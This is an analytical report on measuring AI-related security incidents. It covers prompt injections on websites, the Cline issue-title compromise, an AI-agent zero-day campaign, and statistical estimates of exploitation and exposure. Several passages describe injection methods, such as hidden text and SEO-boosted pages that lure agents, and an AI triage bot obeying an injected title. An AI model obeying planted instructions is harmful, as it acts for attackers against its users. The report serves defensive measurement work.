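Most of these instructions are not attacks in the usual sense. In the Common Crawl data, website operators placed four fifths of them on their own sites, and the main targets were programs that collect web content. The most common instruction told the AI to return random numbers. A site owner who writes this is probably annoyed with scrapers, and a company that collects the content against the owner's wishes is not a typical victim of an attack.

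Only 13 injections contained requests for secrets or a system's hidden instructions. Another 157, which the table includes under disruption, contained commands such as deleting a database. Together they make up about 1.1% of the total.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by asking 13 models to summarize 100 of the injected pages, each in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that the instruction was hidden from human readers. Some of the low rates for other formats are misleading because long pages exceeded the models' limits and produced errors instead of summaries. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

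The 1.6% is not an estimate of how often injections harm anyone. A success in this experiment could be as harmless as a summary in German, and the models had no tools, so they could not send an email or run a command. A real agent could do more damage, but it might also have defences that the experiment left out.

Google searched several editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, and used its Gemini model and human reviewers to sort the matches. It mostly found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to guide or deter AI visitors. A few pages were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but they looked like experiments by individual website authors. Google found no significant number of advanced attacks like those researchers published in 2025.

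Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it doesn't give the counts behind this percentage. If the count rose from 25 to 33, one website author's experiment copied across several pages could explain the increase.

Security companies have found more deliberate attacks. Palo Alto Networks described a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Some used invisible text, and others assembled the instruction after the page had loaded. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both campaigns, the attackers first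 raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to read them.

Palo Alto Networks concludes that attackers are "actively" using prompt injection as a weapon. Attackers are certainly trying to, but the company knows of no confirmed case in which the advertising trick worked. It rates the severity of injections by the attacker's intent because it has little information about which ones succeed. On the ladder of evidence, this counts as an attempted attack, like a request blocked at a firewall.

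All of these searches miss some injections. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a search for known English phrases won't find instructions written in Chinese or in code. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents. None of these searches can reach emails or private documents, which EchoLeak would have used.

### One issue title at Cline

The clearest success was an attack on Cline, a coding agent that used an AI system based on Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports, or "issues", on its GitHub page. On 28 January 2026 someone opened an issue with a prompt injection in its title, and the AI system followed it.

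According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the attacker then tampered with stored files that Cline's automated builds reused, and obtained credentials for publishing the software. On 17 February they reportedly released an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. Cline withdrew the release and cancelled the credential the same day.

The researcher Adnan Khan had published a description of the weakness on 9 February, after his report got no response. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) raises the possibility that somebody read Khan's post and acted before Cline did, but traces the attack to issue number 8904. That issue is twelve days older than the post, so the attacker probably didn't learn of the weakness from the post.

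LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads over eight hours. Fewer machines may have been affected than the headline suggests, because automated builds also download packages and some people download the same one twice. Cline pointed out that OpenClaw isn't malicious, but the attacker could just as easily have shipped a program that steals passwords, as the LiteLLM attackers did a month later.

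Cline published an advisory about the unauthorised release, so the attack left a public trace. A count of injections on the web would still be a poor measure of the danger, because thousands of pages containing requests for random numbers did little, if any, harm, while a single issue title led to the release of unauthorised software that thousands of people downloaded.

### MONAI Label before it had a number

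A zero-day gets a CVE record only if somebody later notices it. Somebody noticed the one in MONAI Label, the medical-imaging program that AI agents attacked in September 2026, only because the attacker was careless.

Amazon found the attacker's control panel on the open internet, with no password. The panel belonged to Cairn, an open-source program that directs AI agents to test systems for weaknesses, and it contained the prompts and a history of the agents' actions. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, describes 148 unsuccessful steps over 16 hours against one university's database and more than 30,000 failed password combinations on another server. This record of failures is especially unusual because decoys and victims' logs rarely show how many other targets an attacker tried and failed to enter.

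The public record took much longer than the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The campaign begins |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the control panel |
| 19 October | The maintainers add a fix to the source code |
| 20 November | Amazon publishes its report, and the CVE record appears |
| 23 November | CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| 26 November | Deadline for federal agencies |

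The flaw had no CVE record for 73 days after the campaign began. Amazon had good reason not to announce it at once, since other attackers could have copied the method before a fix existed. But The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) points out that owners still had no fixed version to install on 21 November, although anyone had been able to study the correction in the source code for a month. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) now lists 0.8.6 as the fixed version.

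Amazon had high confidence that this was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of the flaw in vulnerability databases. This is good evidence that the flaw was not publicly known, but weaker evidence that nobody had used it. The start of exploitation listed in the CVE record, September 2026, is only the date of the first attack that Amazon saw. The vulnerable version dates from 2024 and requires no login by default, so an attacker with a properly secured control panel could have used the flaw earlier without anyone finding out.

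The number of victims is uncertain. Greig reports that the attacker used the same flaw to breach a second university, but according to The Hacker News, Amazon believes this and hasn't confirmed it.

Monthly counts of exploited vulnerabilities are therefore provisional. The list for September, for example, would have had no entry for MONAI Label at the end of that month but would have had one by December.

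### Hosted, home-made and short-lived software

An attack on a hosted service may leave no CVE record. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat service that companies put on their websites. The tokens let them copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which many companies use to store sales records. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. The company that owned Drift found that the intruder had been in its GitHub account months earlier, so the chat software may have had no flaw.

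People who run an agent at home can also create weaknesses that exist on only one machine. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, examined more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. One poster had an agent that strangers could reach over the internet, with its sandbox off and its passwords stored in plain text. No CVE record would cover that combination, because the owner had chosen at least some of the settings.

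Akhond and colleagues also kept 180 of the 358 issues that OpenClaw's developers labelled as security problems. The researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses, and they warn against treating the reports as confirmed vulnerabilities. Reddit users may also describe their setup wrongly. The study is more useful as a list of problems people run into than as a measure of attacks.

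AI-written software may make this gap larger. If someone asks an AI to write a small program, uses it for a week and deletes it, nobody is likely to report its flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises a forecast by FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, that many flaws in such "ephemeral software" will never reach a formal registry. Nobody has counted these flaws. A program that exists for a week on one laptop is a less attractive target than a server that thousands of companies use. The greater danger is probably a mistake that the same AI model repeats in thousands of programs, because an attacker could then look for all those programs at once.

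### What incident databases add

Some databases base each entry on an event rather than a flaw, so they can include attacks that have no CVE record. Four of these databases cover AI, and they differ in what they collect.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near-harm involving AI, from security breaches to faulty medical advice. Its entry on Cline links the prompt injection, the tampered build files, the stolen credential and the unauthorised release in one account. A vulnerability database would tend to split these into separate weaknesses, and might leave out the stolen credential.

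The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically finds AI incidents in news articles from around the world. It can cover far more events than human editors could, but only those that journalists have written about.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the methods people use to attack AI systems. Its case studies, including ShadowRay, show how an attacker combined several methods. Some describe exercises by researchers, so the number of case studies is not a count of crimes. Akhond and colleagues note that ATLAS also names methods, such as indirect prompt injection, that ordinary catalogues of software weaknesses describe poorly.

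The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, records failures of AI models, including security problems, bias and poor performance. It helps with the problem of naming model failures, which the CVE system leaves unsolved. But many of its reports come from tests, and a model that fails a test has not necessarily harmed anybody.

The first two databases have a serious bias because they include only incidents that received publicity. The Cline attack had a good chance of getting attention because it took place on public GitHub pages, a researcher had warned about it, and the story of one AI agent being tricked into spreading another appeals to technology journalists. The databases will omit attacks on companies that notice a strange bill, replace their key and tell nobody, as well as attacks that companies never notice.

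Incident counts also change with press coverage. If newspapers become more interested in AI agents, the number of recorded incidents will rise even if attacks don't, much as CVE records increase when researchers look harder. The number could also fall while attacks increase, if prompt injection becomes so common that it stops being news. Incident databases are good evidence that a kind of attack has happened, and their entries often explain how, but their totals measure frequency no better than CVE counts do.

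### Do these attacks belong in the same count?

Most of these cases are arguably a separate subject from software vulnerabilities. A CVE record identifies which versions of a product owners need to replace, but a stolen key has no version number and the remedy is to cancel it. If the CVE Program gave an identifier to every stolen key, malicious skill and server without a password, the list would become even longer and much less useful to people who have to patch software.

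Counting stolen keys as exploited flaws would also distort useful statistics, such as the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit. That share has a clear meaning only if every exploited item is also a disclosed flaw. Nobody publishes a list of all the keys that thieves could steal, so stolen keys would add to the number exploited without a matching total to divide by.

These are good reasons to keep vulnerability databases narrow, but they don't justify using them to measure harm. A $30,000 loss from a stolen key is the same harm whether the thief exploited a flaw in the gateway, published a malicious package or found the key in a public file.

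Leaving out the other routes can make a rise in victims look like a fall. Suppose that thieves steal keys from 100 companies in one year, 60 through a listed flaw in a gateway and 40 through malicious packages. The next year everyone patches the gateway, so the thieves switch to packages and steal keys from 120 companies. The total number of victims has risen by a fifth, but a report based only on known exploited vulnerabilities would show a fall from 60 to zero.

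A better approach is to count compromised organisations and record separately how the attacker got in, with "unknown" as an option. The victims of Ray's disputed flaw would then all count, whether or not Anyscale is right about the flaw. The 15,387 prompt injections found on the web would add nothing until somebody identified a victim. Attacks that use several routes would need care. The LiteLLM attackers got their publishing credentials through Trivy and then stole secrets from LiteLLM's users, so an organisation that ran both programs could easily be counted twice.

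## Can unlisted exploitation be estimated?

Attackers can exploit a flaw that has a CVE record without anyone adding it to a list of exploited vulnerabilities. To estimate the number of such flaws, researchers can predict which ones attackers will use, adjust for attacks that are discovered late, or measure how much separate lists overlap. All of these methods rely on detected attacks. For AI software, there is too little published data to produce a reliable estimate.

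### What EPSS predicts

For each published CVE record, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the probability that participating sensor networks will record an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. If 1,000 flaws each have an EPSS score of 0.02, about 20 should have at least one recorded attempt in that time. The score doesn't indicate how many systems attackers will try to break into or how many attempts will succeed.

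A working group at FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, oversees EPSS. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3, which was built from data on 192,035 vulnerabilities. The model used 1,477 variables, such as a flaw's age, its vendor, whether exploit code was public and how often people mentioned it on Twitter. It was trained to predict exploitation attempts seen by Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise, which reported the days on which their decoys and intrusion detectors had recorded attempts on each flaw. An attempt counted even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw.

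In a test on data from December 2022, 78.5% of the flaws that the model scored at 0.36 or higher showed exploitation activity within 30 days. Of all the flaws that showed activity, 67.8% had scores in that range.

EPSS version 5 has been in use since 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scores 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. Empirical Security builds the model and sells support for it, so an outside test would be welcome.

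In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran such a test on version 4. They reconstructed each flaw's score as of 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% and checked which flaws CISA listed as exploited in the following 180 days. The selection included 16 of the 40 newly listed flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, and 3 of the 11 published in early 2026. Selecting by CVSS score caught 5 of the 40 and 4 of the 11, but so many flaws shared a score of 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule determined most of the selection.

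This test is harder than everyday use because it leaves out flaws that CISA had already listed within 30 days, including 92 in the 2025 group. EPSS also doesn't predict CISA listings. Still, most of the flaws that CISA listed later were outside the top 5%.

The sensor data behind EPSS reveal more about unlisted exploitation than its predictions do. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reported evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, roughly ten times the number in CISA's whole catalogue at the time. Much of the gap comes from EPSS's looser definition of exploitation, which can count a researcher's harmless scan as an attempt. Jacobs and colleagues couldn't separate researchers from criminals, though they believed researchers caused little of the activity. That belief may be too optimistic for AI software, since GreyNoise attributed one of the two Ollama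 campaigns it observed mainly to researchers.

### From old scores to past exploitation

EPSS looks ahead, but Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, use its old scores to estimate whether attacks have already happened. Their metric, which NIST published and which they call LEV, treats every 30-day period as another chance for sensors to record an attempt:

*LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ × d/30)*

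Here p₁ is the flaw's first EPSS score, p₂ is its score 30 days later, and so on. The last period may be incomplete, so its score is scaled down to the d days it covers. Small scores can combine into a high LEV. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 0.16, but its twenty scores gave an LEV of 0.70.

CVE-2026-0768, a flaw that lets strangers run code on a Langflow server, shows how this works for an AI product. Its CVE record appeared on 23 January 2026, and the first known attacks came on 29 August. GCVE (2026) gives its EPSS score at the time of the first listing as 0.0234. If the score had been the same since January, there would be seven full periods and one of nine days:

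*1 − (1 − 0.0234)⁷ × (1 − 0.0234 × 9/30) ≈ 0.16*

The sensors would therefore have had about a one in six chance of recording an attempt by 29 August. The real score must have varied somewhat. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting langflow package, versions [0,]* (2026) includes an undated copy of the score, 0.0259, which would raise the chance to 17%.

Summing the LEV values of a set of flaws gives the expected number that attackers have exploited. In January 2025, the sum for all CVE records was 39,925, or 14.6% of them. For records published since March 2023, it was only 1.5%, partly because LEV covers fewer periods for newer flaws.

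Mell and Spring call these totals lower bounds. They argue that attackers tend to reuse a flaw that has worked before. EPSS doesn't use past attacks as an input, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited.

The problem with this argument is that if the scores are right on average but too low for exploited flaws, they must be too high for flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and the formula depends on the probability for those. Suppose that 100 flaws all score 0.05 every month, and that attackers exploit only the same five each month. The scores are accurate on average, since 5% of the flaws show activity each month. But over a year the formula gives each flaw a probability of 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, so it predicts 46 exploited flaws when there are only five.

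Real attacks also persist. In the data for version 3, exploited flaws showed activity on an average of more than 500 days over six and a half years, and about two thirds were active in December 2022 alone. LEV could therefore be much too high, at least for flaws whose exploitation sensors can detect. Mell and Spring warn that their equation might wrongly assume independence and that its margin of error is unknown.

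LEV also can't replace a list of exploited flaws, because even a list of every flaw with an LEV of at least 0.1 would include less than 60% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue.

### Low scores for exploited AI flaws

CVE-2026-0768 was in the 82nd percentile of EPSS scores when its exploitation became known. Someone working down the ranking would have had to deal with more than 55,000 other flaws first. Four days later, its score was still only 0.0226.

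Other AI flaws had low scores that later rose sharply. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-0769* (2026) gives an undated score of 0.0166 for another Langflow flaw. The score was 0.38 by 3 September, ten weeks after VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited, according to GCVE's *Langflow eval_custom_component_code Eval Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

For CVE-2025-68613, in the automation tool n8n, EPSS gave more warning. Martinuz and Ceravolo found that its score rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 at 30 days, well before CISA listed it on 11 March 2026. (That listing raises the stricter count of AI flaws in CISA's catalogue from 14 to at least 15, if n8n counts as AI software.)

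These cases don't show that EPSS is badly calibrated for AI software. About two in a hundred flaws with a score of 0.02 should show activity each month, and CVE-2026-0768 may be one of them. A fair test would take all the AI flaws that had such a score on one day, including those nobody attacked, and count how many showed activity in the next 30 days.

There are nevertheless reasons to expect EPSS to do worse on AI products:

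- The sensors mostly use signatures, and many sit at the edge of company networks, so, like decoys, they tend to miss attacks on undisclosed flaws and desktop agents. Version 4 added data from monitoring software on individual machines, which may help.
- Version 3 had no separate variable for vendors with fewer than ten CVE records, so it could learn little about the makers of small AI projects.
- A flaw without a published CVE record has no score. The MONAI Label flaw had none when AI agents exploited it in September. Empirical Security also counted at least 1,983 CVE identifiers in October 2026 that were already public but had no record.

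LEV inherits all these gaps because it uses only EPSS scores. If the sensors can't detect attacks on a product, EPSS will learn to give that product's flaws low scores, and LEV will turn those scores into a low probability of past exploitation.

### Why the exploited share can fall

VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE records peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Garrity cautions that it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with disclosure, because attacks often come months or years later. Statisticians call this problem censoring, which means that observation ends before the event has had time to happen.

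Suppose attackers exploit 1% of flaws in the half-year of publication, another 0.5% in the next half-year and a final 0.5% in the one after that. This never changes, but in the fourth half-year researchers publish twice as many flaws as before. At the end of that half-year, the numbers are:

| Published in | CVE records | Exploited so far | Share so far | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-year 1 | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
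| Half-year 2 | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Half-year 3 | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Half-year 4 | 20,000 | 200 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The share seems to have halved, although attackers are behaving as before. A ratio like VulnCheck's would fall too. In half-year 3, attackers start exploiting 200 flaws of all ages, which is 2.0% of that period's 10,000 records. In half-year 4, they start exploiting 300, which is 1.5% of 20,000. The ratio falls because the extra records are counted immediately, while half of their exploitation is still to come.

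A cohort curve avoids this mistake. It follows the flaws published in one period and shows what share attackers have exploited by each age, so researchers can compare old and new flaws at the same age. In the example, all four groups reach 1.0% by the end of the half-year in which they were published.

The real figures allow one such comparison, at 31 days after publication. Garrity groups flaws by half-year, so his figure of 194 quickly exploited flaws for 2025 presumably covers a half-year, which makes it about 0.8% of roughly 24,000 records. For the first half of 2026 the share was 0.6%. Censoring can explain little of that drop. (If the 194 covers the whole of 2025, the share rose from 0.4% instead.)

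To estimate how many flaws from a recent period attackers will eventually exploit, researchers can divide the number so far by the share that is normally known at that age:

*eventual number = number so far ÷ share normally known by that age*

For half-year 4 in the example, this gives 200 ÷ 0.5 = 400. The method works only if the delays stay the same. If attackers had become faster, so that 80% of exploitation now came in the first half-year, the right answer would be 200 ÷ 0.8 = 250.

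Nobody knows the delays well enough to make this correction with confidence. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 298 days between disclosure and the first evidence of exploitation, and the gap was more than three and a half years for a quarter of flaws. VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days. The two medians come from different sets of flaws and different ways of dating exploitation.

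Catalogue maintainers cause some of the delay. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, 64% of the exploitation dates were the dates a catalogue listed the flaw, and only 23% were first-hand observations, almost all from decoys. More than a quarter of the dates fell on days when somebody added or imported a large batch. For example, 324 entries in Shadowserver's catalogue date from 14 October 2023, when it received several years of older data. VulnCheck also uses Shadowserver's data, so a similar batch may have contributed to VulnCheck's 2.7% peak in the same half-year.

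### A Langflow flaw listed after 782 days

CVE-2024-37014 lets anyone who can reach a Langflow server run Python code on it. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-37014* (2024), the record appeared on 10 June 2024 and links to a public description of how to exploit the flaw. VulnCheck first listed it as exploited on 1 August 2026, 782 days later. Anyone using VulnCheck's list the day before to study Langflow flaws from 2024 would have counted this one as unexploited.

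Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed because VulnCheck set up its Langflow decoys only in 2026, so the late listing doesn't show that attackers waited two years. A cohort curve can't distinguish slow attackers from slow detection, because both lead to a late listing. It also leaves out any flaw whose exploitation nobody ever reports.

### Estimating from overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them and letting them go. Later they make a second catch and count the tagged fish in it. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes the simplest formula for this, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

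*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

If biologists tag the n₁ = 100 fish in a first catch and then find tags on m = 10 of the n₂ = 50 fish in a second, about a fifth of the lake's fish must have tags. The lake therefore holds about n₁n₂/m = 100 × 50 / 10 = 500 fish. Engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several people have inspected it.

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of exploited flaws by multiplying the sizes of two lists and dividing by the number of flaws on both. At the end of August 2026, VulnCheck had listed twelve exploited Langflow flaws and CISA had listed six, all of which were also on VulnCheck's list. The formula gives 12 × 6 / 6 = 12, which would mean that VulnCheck's list was complete.

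Chapman's formula, a common correction for small numbers, also gives (12 + 1) × (6 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 12. Both formulas return the length of the longer list whenever it contains all of the shorter one. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* counted only five Langflow flaws in CISA's catalogue before the new attacks, but with that count the uncorrected formula still gives 12 × 5 / 5 = 12.

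About a day after Reiter and colleagues published the twelve flaws, VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on a thirteenth, CVE-2026-0768. Researchers had reported it privately in July 2025, and an advisory had been public since January. *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck as saying that the company had more than 50 detections in one morning and knew of no public exploit. The attackers were looking for OpenAI and Amazon keys, among other secrets. By 1 September there had been more than 360 attempts from about 20 addresses.

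All the early attacks hit decoys in the United Kingdom. VulnCheck might have missed these attacks if it had placed its decoys only in other countries.

The new flaw doesn't disprove the estimate of twelve. Attackers may have first used it on 29 August, which would have raised the total from twelve to thirteen that day. But the estimate was never informative, because exploited flaws don't meet the assumptions behind the formula.

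### How each assumption fails

The lists would have to be independent, so that being on one doesn't make an exploited flaw more likely to be on the other. But VulnCheck accepts public reports of exploitation, including CISA's catalogue, so it should eventually list everything CISA does. The formula would then return twelve even if attackers were using fifty Langflow flaws. This kind of dependence makes the estimate too low.

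Adding a third catalogue may not help, because it may rely on the same reports as the others. The catalogue Previdian listed CVE-2026-0768 on 29 August, but GCVE's copy of the entry gives the evidence as a "public report", which could well have been VulnCheck's.

Lists that cover different software cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one company watches WordPress and another watches AI servers, their lists will share almost no flaws. Two lists of 50 flaws with one in common would give an estimate of 2,500 flaws in total.

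The population of exploited flaws would also have to be closed, with no new flaws added between the two lists. Suppose attackers are using ten flaws in June, and one list contains five of them. By August they are using twenty, and a second list contains ten of those. On average the lists will share 2.5 flaws, so the formula gives 5 × 10 / 2.5 = 20. That is right for August but twice the true number for June. As attackers keep adding flaws, the estimate will soon be too low, which for Langflow could have happened within a day.

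Finally, every exploited flaw would need the same chance of getting onto a given list. Sensors easily detect a flaw that criminals use against thousands of servers, but a flaw that one spy uses against three companies may never be discovered. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all known exploited flaws never showed up in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than 10% of organisations.

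Such differences make the estimate too low. Suppose attackers are using ten conspicuous flaws, each with an 80% chance of being on each list, and ten obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each list will contain nine flaws, and the two will share 6.5. The formula gives 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12, although attackers are using twenty.

With three or more lists, researchers can allow for some of the dependence between the lists. But *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) points out that they still have to make an assumption they can't test with the data.

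For Langflow, the dependence between the lists and the unequal chances of being listed both lower the estimate, so twelve was a minimum, provided all twelve listings were correct.

### Data that would allow a better estimate

A comparison of sightings would be more useful than a comparison of lists. VulnCheck's decoys detected attacks on ten of its 28 exploited AI flaws, and other organisations reported the other 18. If VulnCheck published how many of the ten those organisations had also detected for themselves, the overlap formula would give a different total in each case:

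| Of VulnCheck's ten, also detected by others | Total detected by others | Estimated number of exploited AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 28 |
| 8 | 26 | 33 |
| 5 | 23 | 46 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 |

Possible estimates of the unlisted share of exploitation range from zero to more than two thirds. Even with the right number, the estimate would probably be too low, because most sensors detect the same noisy attacks on exposed servers. But it would at least depend on evidence from separate observers. Each entry would have to name everyone who had seen the attacks first-hand, and GCVE's format for exploitation claims could include those names.

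Bonhomme and Dulaunoy want catalogues to publish the date of the first observed attack separately from the listing date, which would help with the cohort curves. For CVE-2024-37014, the attack date could show whether VulnCheck had found an attack from July 2026 or had learned of one from 2024.

To test EPSS and LEV on AI products, researchers would need a sample of AI flaws that includes many with no recorded exploitation attempts, and the date of the first recorded attempt on each of the others. The companies that supply data to EPSS could probably assemble this sample. Mell and Spring asked for similar data on vulnerabilities in general, because none was public. If the companies also counted how many organisations recorded each attack, researchers could see which flaws were too obscure for most sensors to pick up.

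Decoy operators could also publish which flaws they were monitoring for attacks and since when, even if they detected none. VulnCheck described the August attacks on CVE-2026-0768 as the first it had observed. If its decoys had been set up to detect such attacks since the spring, the months without a detection are good evidence that few people were using the flaw against exposed Langflow servers. But if VulnCheck wrote the detection rule in late August and didn't check its older traffic, the lack of earlier detections isn't evidence of that.

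## How can victims and harm be measured?

To estimate the harm from a vulnerability, researchers need to know how many systems run the software, how many of those systems attackers can break into, how many they do break into, and how much damage each break-in causes. For AI software, internet scans give rough counts of the systems attackers could reach, but there is very little public data on victims or losses.

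The calculation itself is simple:

*loss = systems installed × share reachable × share still vulnerable × share attacked × share of attacked systems compromised × average loss per compromised system*

Each share applies to the systems left after the previous step, so an error anywhere carries through to the end. The builder Langflow is a good test because its exploitation is unusually well documented, but even there most of the steps have no figure:

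| Step | Public figure for Langflow in 2026 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | None | Nobody can scan for private copies |
| Reachable from the internet | About 7,000 (June) | Includes old scan results |
| Still vulnerable | "Hundreds" (August) | No exact number or method |
| Attacked | None | Decoys record attacks only on themselves |
| Compromised | None | Victims rarely report the product |
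| Loss per compromise | None | Victims rarely publish their costs |

### Exposed and vulnerable Langflow servers

The figure of 7,000 exposed Langflow servers spread in June, when attacks on CVE-2026-5027 became public. The Stack attributed it to the search engine Censys. VPNCentral's *Langflow Vulnerability Exploited to Execute Malicious Code on Exposed AI Servers* traces it to a post linked to VulnCheck that cited a Censys query, and notes that not all of these servers are vulnerable. A more serious caveat, which Hexnode attributes to the news site BleepingComputer, is that the number includes historical scan results, so some of the servers may have been offline for a long time.

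In August, Reiter and colleagues wrote that VulnCheck could see "hundreds" of Langflow servers that were still active and vulnerable. They didn't explain how VulnCheck identified the servers or which of the twelve exploited flaws the servers had.

Both figures could be right. The larger one covers every server that appeared in the search, including patched servers and possibly some that had gone offline. Owners also had two more months to update or disconnect their servers before the smaller count. Dividing "hundreds" by 7,000 suggests that about 3% to 13% of exposed servers were vulnerable, but this percentage isn't reliable because the figures come from different months and probably different methods.

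A server's settings can also affect whether it is vulnerable. Exploiting CVE-2026-5027 officially requires an account, but VPNCentral notes that Langflow's automatic login can remove that requirement. A scanner that checks only the version number would treat a server with a strong password and one with no login as equally vulnerable.

Even an accurate scan counts only the servers online when it runs, so it can miss servers that were exposed and attacked at other times of the year. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular told The Stack that such scans miss AI tools because the tools "come and go on the schedule of individual developers".

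A single scan can't show how many servers are exposed over a year, because that also depends on how long each one stays online. If 500 vulnerable servers are online at any moment and each stays up for 30 days on average, about 6,600 different servers will be exposed over a year, counting the first 500 and the roughly 6,100 that replace them. If each stays up for 180 days on average, the total is only about 1,500, although a scan would still find 500.

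### From vulnerable servers to losses

Attacks on decoys show that exposed servers are in danger, but not how many real servers have a firewall, run in a sealed container or disappear before anyone finds them. The following two scenarios use invented figures, and the public data is too thin to rule out either:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable servers exposed during the year | 1,500 | 6,600 |
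| Share compromised | 20% | 80% |
| Servers compromised | 300 | 5,280 |
| Average loss | $500 | $10,000 |
| Total loss | $150,000 | $52.8 million |

The high estimate is 352 times the low one. The largest part of that gap comes from the average loss, which differs by a factor of 20 between the two estimates. A cryptocurrency miner on a small cloud machine may cost its owner less than $500, while Sysdig's worst case for a stolen cloud account was more than $46,000 a day.

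Both scenarios also leave out servers that a scan can't detect. Attacks through CVE-2025-34291, for example, use a logged-in user's browser, which may be able to reach a Langflow server inside a company's network. Someone who has already broken into that network can reach the server too.

Researchers can sometimes count victims directly, as Oligo did when it found hundreds of compromised Ray clusters. A similar search for compromised Langflow servers would narrow the range of victim estimates much more than another count of exposed servers.

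### How many OpenClaw agents were exposed?

Published figures for the agent OpenClaw are much larger than those for Langflow, and the highest is six times the lowest.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed copies of the OpenClaw agent on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys published its query, so the count is easy to check. The query matches web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after the agent's two earlier names. The project had been renamed OpenClaw only two days before the count, and the query would have missed any copies that already had a new title. Censys also couldn't count copies behind Cloudflare's tunnels, which give remote access without exposing the machine directly.

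Most of the copies that Censys found still required a token, a kind of password, before a visitor could use them. Strangers therefore could not necessarily use an exposed agent, though a flaw in the login could let them in.

The security-rating company SecurityScorecard found more exposed copies of OpenClaw, with an early total of 40,214 at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The total later passed 135,000. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* doesn't explain how the company recognised a copy or whether it removed copies from the total when they went offline, and if it didn't remove them, the total could only rise.

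CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, queried Censys's data on 31 March and found 63,070 live copies. The query looked for software that Censys had identified as OpenClaw, mostly on one port, rather than for page titles, so the result can't soundly be compared with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 or Censys's January figure. The blog nonetheless uses SecurityScorecard's number to conclude that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks. Measured against Censys's January figure, exposure would have almost tripled. Exposure may well have risen sharply in February and then fallen, but we can't tell from these counts by how much.

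SecurityScorecard's estimates of how many copies were vulnerable are even harder to reconcile. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of deployments were vulnerable, but also that SecurityScorecard linked 1,493 copies to known vulnerabilities, which is less than 4% of 40,214. SecurityScorecard's own figure is 35.4% for flaws that let an attacker run code. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* describes 15,200 vulnerable copies and 42,900 internet addresses, and dividing the first number by the second gives the same percentage. If those descriptions are right, SecurityScorecard divided copies by addresses, although one address can host several copies.

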